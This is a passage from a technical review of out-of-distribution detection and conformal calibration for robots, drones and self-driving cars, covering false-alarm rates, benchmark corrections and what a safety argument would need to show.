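The combination was better than the single scores on every set, and the worst results improved the most. But its calibration images came from the training dataset. If the pretrained networks had been trained on those 5,000 images, the calibration scores were not exchangeable with scores from new images. The measured false-positive rates still stayed within the limit for all four pairs of network and dataset.

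The engineer can also avoid the strict p-value limits by using any fixed rule to combine the scores into one number. That number is itself a score, so a conformal threshold on it gives a valid false-positive rate. For example, the engineer can rank each score on one held-out set, take an input's lowest rank, and calibrate that rank on a second held-out set. This takes more data but doesn't require correcting for dependence between the scores.

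### Benchmark results with the correction

Novello and colleagues argue that OOD detection and conformal prediction need each other, since OOD research designs scores and conformal prediction provides a way to interpret them. They also recompute benchmark AUROCs. An AUROC depends on false-positive rates measured on a finite test set, and these can be too low by chance, so Novello and colleagues replace each measured rate with a 99%-confidence upper limit from Bates and colleagues' simulation method. The results below are for a ResNet-18.

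| In-distribution | OOD | MSP, usual | MSP, corrected | MaxLogit, usual | MaxLogit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.0% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.4% | 78.9% | 81.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.6% | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.2% | 88.8% | 91.3% | 89.9% |

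The correction subtracts 0.9 to 1.6 points and never changes which of the two scores does better, but on five of the six rows it is larger than the difference between them. It doesn't account for chance in the choice of OOD images, because it changes only the false-positive side of the curve.

### A driving simulator

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested conformal p-values on an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. One network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and another uses this estimate and the car's speed to control the brakes. The car approaches from about 100 metres at 90 to 100 km/h. Training used rain levels up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100, and heavier rain counts as OOD. The rain affects only the image, not the road's grip, but in one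 run heavier rain caused an error of almost 11 metres in the distance estimate, and the car crashed.

The network outputs a distance instead of classes, so neither detector uses MSP or MaxLogit. One detector scores an image by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. The other uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), which trains a network to map ordinary images close to a single point, and scores an image by its distance from that point. Both compare an image's score with the scores of 2,040 calibration images.

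A single p-value per frame would raise too many false alarms, so the detectors combine $N$ p-values into

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_i^{\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon,$$

which grows when many of them are low. The SVDD detector takes the p-values from the last $N$ frames and raises an alarm when $\log M$ exceeds a threshold. The autoencoder produces $N$ slightly different reconstructions of the current frame, and its detector adds up $\log M$ over time, less a fixed amount per frame.

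Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 approaches, 108 of them with ordinary rain throughout. They tried six settings of each detector. Every setting detected all 92 approaches with heavy rain, and none raised more than two false alarms in the other 108. The average delay was between 12 and 21 frames, at 20 frames a second. With $N = 5$, raising the SVDD threshold from 8 to 9 reduced the false alarms from two to one and lengthened the delay from 15.1 to 20.9 frames.

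These are good results, but conformal prediction does not guarantee them. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for alarm thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames. They don't mention using separate episodes for the search. Even with fresh episodes, zero false alarms in 108 episodes would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.7% per episode at 95% confidence.

The p-values also depend on each other, as the paper acknowledges for successive frames. If they were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, $M$ would average 1, and the chance of $\log M$ reaching 14, one of the thresholds used with $N = 10$, would be below one in a million. But if ten frames are practically identical and the first has a p-value of 0.01, all ten do, and $\log M$ is 19, which would happen in 1% of windows. The autoencoder's reconstructions also share the peculiarities of a single image. In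 an ordinary run, its detector reacted to a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

A second experiment used a network that steers directly from camera images, with black lines painted on the road to mislead it. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 attacked episodes, of which 69 ended in a crash. The calibration set had only 127 images, and the paper gives no false-alarm count for this experiment.

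### Dependent and drifting data

Calibrating on whole episodes handles dependence within an episode but not changes from month to month. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses one score per run for a two-armed robot, warns that worn hardware, sensor drift and changed operator behaviour all weaken the guarantee. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates on familiar tasks and applies the threshold to new ones. It claims only that exchangeability holds approximately there and, as evidence, reports that successful runs had similar scores on familiar and new tasks.

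One response is to give recent calibration scores more weight. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) describes earlier methods in which the weight shrinks by a constant factor with age, and proposes learning the weights instead. But if each score counts 1% less than the next newer one, the total weight can never exceed that of 100 scores at full weight, so the lowest possible p-value is about 1% no matter how long the machine has been running. Guarantees for weighted scores also weaken as the old data differ more from the new, and the engineer usually can't measure by how much.

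Another response is to adjust the threshold continually. *CoCoNav* (2026) does this with the error margin of a robot that predicts how pedestrians will move. Once the robot sees where they went, it compares its error with the margin and updates the margin, which limits how often errors exceed it over the whole run. An OOD detector receives no feedback on whether its alarms were false. If it adjusted its threshold until 5% of recent inputs raised an alarm, the alarm rate would stay at 5% even after every input had become OOD.

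*Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) instead estimates when a distribution changed. It adapts conformal p-values to data that depend on their recent past and tests the method on sequences of 500 observations with a change after the 200th. The estimated ranges stayed close to the true change point, even when the data only roughly met the method's assumptions. The method could help an engineer decide which calibration data are out of date, but it doesn't set an alarm threshold.

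### Errors that a valid false-positive rate permits

Calibration can make MSP and MaxLogit keep their false-positive rate without making them good detectors, because a valid false-positive rate doesn't limit how many OOD inputs they miss. For example, a detector that ignores the input and assigns a random score can have a valid rate of 5% and still miss 95% of OOD inputs. Magesh and colleagues note that no theory can limit misses without some knowledge of the OOD inputs to come.

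The limit also applies only to the overall false-positive rate on ordinary inputs, so the earlier mixture, with rates of 1% on easy inputs and 41% on hard ones, satisfies it. Setting a separate threshold for each known group at a nominal 5% rate requires at least 19 calibration scores per group, and far more for the thresholds to be reliable.

Calibration also does not make alarms relevant to the task. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* states that its guarantee does not rule out missed failures or alarms on runs that succeed in unfamiliar conditions. The drone's setting with four obstacles was unfamiliar but harmless, and MSP would probably have flagged most of those batches even with a threshold calibrated on held-out batches.

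### Limiting misses with human feedback

The human-feedback system of Vishwakarma and colleagues, described earlier, puts the 5% limit on misses instead of false positives.

The system has to wait for enough anomalies to arrive. In a simulation, Vishwakarma and colleagues counted how many inputs went to the expert before the system could let any pass.

| Share of OOD inputs | Inputs before any could pass | Anomalies among them |
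|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | about 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | about 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | about 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | about 354 |

The system needed roughly 350 confirmed anomalies in each case. Until it had them, its false-positive rate was effectively 100%. The final rate depends on how well the score separates anomalies from ordinary inputs. With the bell curves in this simulation, even the ideal threshold for missing 5% of anomalies flags about 11% of ordinary inputs. The simulation used narrower safety margins than the theorem requires, with constants tuned by trial, so the proven version would take longer.

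Each guarantee can fail when the distribution behind it changes. A conformal threshold's false-positive rate depends only on the ordinary data, so it holds for any kind of anomaly but not when the ordinary data change. The human-feedback threshold's miss rate depends only on the anomalies, so new kinds of anomaly can push it above the guaranteed limit. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore set the threshold using only the most recent confirmed anomalies and, when they detect a change, start again by sending every input to the expert. In their tests, a window of 5,000 anomalies allowed earlier detection than one of 10,000, but its wider margin of error meant that more ordinary inputs went to the expert afterwards.

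## What this means for systems that control machines

When MSP or MaxLogit falls below the threshold, the controller may stop the machine, slow it down, switch to a simpler program or hand control to a person. If the input was ordinary, this false alarm disrupts the machine's work for no benefit.

### What a false alarm costs

The mildest consequence of false alarms is lost time. Suppose a robot arm needs one minute per task and waits three minutes for a person after each alarm. If 5% of ordinary tasks raise an alarm, the arm spends about 13% of its time waiting. If 15% do, it spends about 31% of its time waiting. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls this a loss of availability, meaning the system's readiness to do its job.

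The response to a detector's alarm can also be dangerous. A robot arm can usually freeze where it is, but a car that brakes sharply on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Handing control to a person who wasn't paying attention is risky too.

Frequent false alarms also give operators a reason to react slowly or switch the detector off, and they will then respond late to a real alarm or miss it. The robot studies discussed below count false alarms, but they don't measure lost time, accidents caused by stopping, or how operators react. Engineers have to estimate those effects for their particular machine.

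### How many alarms are real

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is shifted, where an episode is one complete run of a task. The detector catches 95% of shifted episodes and has a false-positive rate of 5% per episode. In 100,000 episodes, 100 are shifted and 95 of those raise an alarm. The other 99,900 are ordinary and produce 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of shifted episodes, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

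$$\text{share of real alarms} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table shows what happens when one of the two rates changes.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 15% | 95 | 14,985 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

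Even if a detector catches every shifted episode, nearly all its alarms come from ordinary episodes. For about half of its alarms to be correct, its false-positive rate must be as low as the share of episodes that are shifted. A conformal threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate needs at least 999 calibration episodes.

An alarm is informative even when only 2% of alarms are real. It raises the probability of a shift from 0.1% to 1.9%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 19,000. Whether an alarm justifies a response depends on the consequences of responding. Suppose every shifted episode ends in an accident unless the machine stops. The detector then prevents 95 accidents but causes 4,995 needless stops. If more than 1.9% of those stops cause an equally serious accident, the machine is safer without the detector.

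A second detector can filter the alarms. If it has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, 90 real alarms and 250 false ones remain, so 27% are real. MSP and MaxLogit would make a poor pair because both are computed from the same logits and can fail on the same inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong actions and failed tasks

The calculation assumes that a shifted episode needs a response. Engineers use a single confidence score to judge whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the chosen action is wrong and whether the task will fail, even though these questions can have different answers.

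| Situation | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong action? | Failed task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone among four obstacles instead of nine | Yes | No more often than usual | No more often than usual |
| Ordinary image that a classifier gets wrong | No | Yes | Depends on how the machine uses the label |
| Robot arm that misses an object, then grasps it at the second attempt | No | Yes, at first | No |
| Drone in a strong wind that its camera image doesn't show | No | Reasonable for still air | More often than usual |

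Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is most directly related to whether the system will choose a wrong action. The relationship is weaker when several actions are equally good, because the softmax can split probability among them. A calibrated threshold limits how often familiar inputs are flagged as unfamiliar, but not how often correct actions are flagged as wrong.

### A perfect detector that misses errors

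Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting unfamiliar inputs substitutes for detecting errors. They simulated a perfect OOD detector using the datasets' labels, so it flagged every OOD image and no in-distribution image. They then counted how many of a classifier's mistakes it caught.

Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as in-distribution data. They paired each with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. With two networks per dataset, this gave 54 scenarios.

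In most of the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed an even larger share with altered and adversarial images. All the missed errors were on ordinary test images. With new classes, every image the detector flagged was an error, because the network has no correct label to give. On the other sets, the detector also flagged many images that the network had classified correctly.

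Their brightness example shows both problems. A ResNet-34 classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 55.2% after they tripled the brightness. With 10,000 images of each kind, the network would make 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the bright ones. A perfect OOD detector would flag all the bright images and so catch 88% of the errors, but 55% of its alarms would be for images the network had classified correctly.

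These percentages depend on the proportion of OOD images in the test, which may be far higher than in real use. If one input in 1,000 shows a new class and the same network misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary inputs, 100,000 inputs will produce 100 errors on new classes and about 6,290 on ordinary inputs. Even a perfect OOD detector would then catch less than 2% of all errors. The 7% figure therefore understates the problem for any machine whose inputs are mostly familiar.

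Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, including MSP and the energy score, on both tasks. The detectors that did best at finding OOD images weren't always the best at finding errors. For the five detectors that needed a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold that best balanced catching targets and avoiding false alarms on the test data. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the detectors would perform at a false-positive rate fixed beforehand.

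They recommend judging detectors by the errors they catch, and suggest leaving misclassified images out of the data used to set a threshold. A threshold set to flag 5% of correctly classified images will flag more than 5% of all ordinary inputs if misclassified ones tend to score lower. Limiting flags to 5% of correct classifications may be the better target for a machine that should stop only when the classifier is wrong, as long as the engineer states which group the 5% refers to.

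### Token probabilities in robot policies

Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models, which control an arm from camera images and a written instruction. Two of them, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, produce movements as a series of tokens from a fixed list and use a softmax to choose each one. Their token probabilities are therefore closely related to MSP.

*SAFE* (2025) tested whether these probabilities predict failed tasks. The simplest baseline is the lowest probability among the tokens generated for the next movement. If the policy always picks its most likely token, this is the lowest MSP among those tokens. Other baselines average the token probabilities or use entropy.

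The simulated test had ten household tasks with 50 runs each. Three randomly chosen tasks were left out of training, and the results are averages over three such choices. The AUROC in the table measures how well each detector separates failed runs from successful ones on those unseen tasks.

| Detector | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 53.8% | 69.4% |
| Average token probability | 51.6% | 58.0% |
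| Highest token entropy | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| Average token entropy | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| STAC-Single | Not applicable | 81.2% |
| Cosine distance to earlier runs | 69.5% | 84.6% |
| SAFE, version with memory (LSTM) | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| SAFE, version without memory (MLP) | 73.5% | 80.4% |

On OpenVLA, the token scores were hardly better than guessing. On π0-FAST, the probability of the least likely token was somewhat informative but performed much worse than the other detectors. Part of the gap comes from training data. The SAFE detectors are small networks that learn from the policy's internal activations in successful and failed runs, and the cosine detector compares activations with those from both kinds of run. STAC-Single only measures whether successive planned movements agree, but it still beat the token probabilities by almost 12 points.

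Run length could have distorted these results. The simulator ended a run as soon as the robot succeeded but let failing runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would have scored 100%. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing all runs of a task at the length of the shortest run.

The paper also checked false-positive rates by calibrating time-varying conformal thresholds on successful runs of familiar tasks and applying them to successful runs of unseen tasks. The SAFE detectors stayed close to the nominal rate on two of the five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. None of the baselines kept to the nominal rate on all five either. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this test because it requires the new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. That condition also fails in the normal use of a general-purpose robot, which meets new tasks all the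 time.

For the same reason, the paper argues against treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure. The robot may still complete a task that differs from its training data.

Many current policies have no token probabilities. The related model π0 produces continuous movements by gradually refining random noise, and the paper leaves π0's token columns blank. Computing MSP or MaxLogit for such a policy requires adding a classifier.

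### Successful runs that look like failures

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies continuous policies of this kind. Its framework, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs and treats failures as OOD. It computes a single score at each moment and raises an alarm when the score crosses a time-varying conformal threshold with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% per run.

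In simulation, they raised a camera by 10 cm mid-run to imitate a bump. Thresholds calibrated on undisturbed runs still worked well. On real robots, they had two arms fold a towel or clean up a spill, then changed the starting conditions. In the folding task, the towel began crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula. In the cleaning task, the towel was green instead of white or grey. With thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run.

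Small calibration sets could explain a small part of this excess. A 5% false-positive rate requires at least 19 calibration runs. Xu and colleagues set the width of the ordinary-condition thresholds using 23 successful runs for towel folding, but only 12 or 18 for the spill. With 12 runs, even a threshold at the most extreme calibration score has an average false-positive rate of 1/13, or 7.7%, when conditions haven't changed. That can't explain a rate near 100%, so most of the excess must come from the new conditions.

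They note that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and suggest perhaps counting these runs as failures. That is reasonable if the user wants smooth movements. But if the user only wants a folded towel, the alarms were false positives, and redefining failure after seeing them would hide that.

The other remedy is to calibrate separately in each setting. This requires successful runs in the new setting, which a robot doesn't have when it first enters that setting. A detector's alarm rate can therefore be uncontrolled when its user most needs to know whether the robot is working properly.

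### Wrong predictions that don't matter

A self-driving car's prediction errors are also not equally dangerous. The car predicts how other road users will move and plans its route accordingly. Failing to predict that a car in the next lane will turn is harmless if that car turns away, but may cause a crash if it turns into the self-driving car's lane.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that responds only to harmful errors. The prediction network generates many possible futures, and the planner calculates a cost for each from measures such as the distance to other cars and the time to a collision. As events unfold, the detector raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all the predicted costs.

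They tested it on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving, built from recorded data. People labelled 3.5% of these as containing a harmful prediction error. For each detector, the table gives the threshold that did best on the labelled data. A false alarm here is an alarm on a stretch without a harmful error.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost against predicted costs | 94.6% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
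| Time to collision | 86.4% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Possible collision if the other driver is hostile | 86.2% | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the actual movement | 69.3% | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The likelihood detector flags movements that the network considered improbable. Unlike MSP, it needs to observe what the other car does, but like MSP, it uses the network's probabilities without accounting for consequences. With about 90 harmful errors in the data, its rates imply roughly 68 real alarms and 1,140 false ones, so about 6% of its alarms were real. The same calculation for the cost detector gives 83 real alarms and 208 false ones, so about 29% were real. Two older tests that also use costs reached AUROCs of 91.2% and 93.2%, which suggests that the cost information matters more than the particular algorithm.

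The difference was even larger on recordings of human drivers, which contained no collisions or unsafe scenarios. At the chosen threshold, the likelihood detector flagged 58.5% of the stretches, while the cost detector flagged 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on its setting.

Farid and colleagues also prove limits on the detector's errors. They define an anomaly as an actual cost in the top 5% of the predicted cost distribution. The detector can't see that distribution directly, so it draws $M$ samples and raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as all but $n$ of them. When there is no anomaly, this can happen only if at most $n$ samples fall in the top 5%, so

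$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{M}{i}\, 0.05^{\,i}\, 0.95^{\,M-i}.$$

With $n = 0$, the limit is $0.95^M$, which drops below 5% at 59 samples. The limit on misses is one minus that limit, or about 95% at 59 samples, so the proof can't give a useful limit on both errors at once.

These limits account for the random sampling of costs, but not for whether a top-5% cost is dangerous. When Farid and colleagues set the detector to miss at most 5% of anomalies, it missed 13.9% of the errors that people had labelled harmful. They attribute this mainly to the difference between the definitions of an anomaly and a harmful error. They also misread the false-alarm limit as a limit on the share of alarms that are false, the same mistake as in the extended drone paper.

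### Rules for a fair test

A detector on a moving machine produces a series of scores, and testing it raises problems that don't arise with separate photographs. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on simulated robots and games, with faults such as sensor noise and stuck motors. None of the detectors used MSP or MaxLogit, but the paper's rules apply to any score.

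Detector scores drift during a normal run. If a fault always starts a third of the way through, a test that compares later scores with earlier ones in the same run may count this drift as detection. Mittag and colleagues therefore paired each faulty run with a fault-free run that used the same random seed, and compared the two at the same moment. When they applied the within-run test to runs without any fault, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find one. Including the agent's actions in the detector seemed to improve the AUROC by 9 points in a pilot with the within-run test, but by only 1 point in the full comparison.

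They also chose the severity of each fault without looking at any detector's results, because researchers could otherwise pick severities that happen to suit their own method. They measured how much the fault changed the run and excluded 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, for instance because a higher setting had less effect than a lower one.

Finally, they trained ten separate policies in each environment and treated each policy as one observation when calculating uncertainty. Running a single policy thousands of times shows how well a detector works on that policy, but not how much the result would change after retraining. Retraining may also explain why MaxLogit's results differed so much between the two versions of the drone experiment.

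The paper's own method, which compares how predictable a movement is forwards and backwards in time, did well by these rules. A simpler control that used only the forward prediction did about equally well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the control.

They set thresholds for a nominal false-positive rate of 5% per time step, using 20 clean episodes per policy reserved for this. On clean test episodes, 14 of the 15 detectors had average false-positive rates between 4.7% and 5.1%, and the other averaged 4.2%. A properly calibrated threshold can therefore stay close to its nominal rate on a machine whose conditions haven't changed. But a false-positive rate of 5% per time step would be far too high for triggering an emergency stop.

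### Reasons to keep the scores

MSP and MaxLogit add almost no computing time because the network already produces the logits. Some alternatives are much slower. Xu and colleagues found that the full version of STAC, which compares 256 planned movements, took 1.45 seconds per time step and usually raised its alarms after a successful run would have ended. The SAFE detectors are also fast, adding less than a millisecond, but they require a collection of labelled failures.

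The scores are also available before the machine moves, whereas the cost-based detector in the drone experiment needed a batch of flights first. The driving detector is also cost-based, but it updates its costs continually and can respond to a shrinking time to collision before any contact. Even then, the other car must already have started to move unexpectedly.

Hendrycks and Gimpel, and later Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, found that MSP often ranks errors well for ordinary classifiers. The results from *SAFE* suggest that this may not hold for robot policies.

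It therefore makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A machine can slow down slightly, take a second image or save the input for later labelling even if only 2% of alarms are real, because these responses cause little disruption. An emergency stop needs stronger evidence, such as a rising cost or an alarm from a second detector that uses different information.

### What a safety argument would have to show

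A safety argument is a documented case that a machine is acceptably safe for a particular use. Anyone who relies on MSP or MaxLogit in a safety argument has to name the hazard that the alarm should prevent and show that low scores precede it. A high AUROC on new image classes isn't evidence that the score predicts collisions or dropped objects.

The argument also needs a false-positive rate per episode, measured on ordinary episodes that were not used in training or calibration. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 independent episodes, even if there are no false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the detector catches at least 95% of a particular kind of shift, they need 59 independent shifted episodes without a miss. They should choose the shifts without looking at the scores. They also have to list the changes that the network can't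 observe, such as the wind in the drone experiment, and provide another safeguard for them.

An alarm must come early enough to be useful. A car at 90 km/h travels 15 to 26 metres during the average delay of Cai and Koutsoukos's emergency-braking detectors, before it begins to brake. Anyone arguing that a system is safe has to add this delay to the time the response takes, and show that the machine can still reach a safe state.

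The same calculation should include needless responses, since the accidents they cause could outweigh the ones the detector prevents. If a person has to take over, engineers should test the takeover with operators who have already experienced the expected number of false alarms. An operator who knows that the next alarm in a trial will be real is likely to react faster than one who has had 50 false alarms since the last real one.

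These results apply only to the trained network that was tested, under the test conditions. Retraining the network or using it in new surroundings can invalidate them, so the safety argument should cover who checks the alarm rate during use, which changes require recalibration, and what the machine may do until recalibration is complete.
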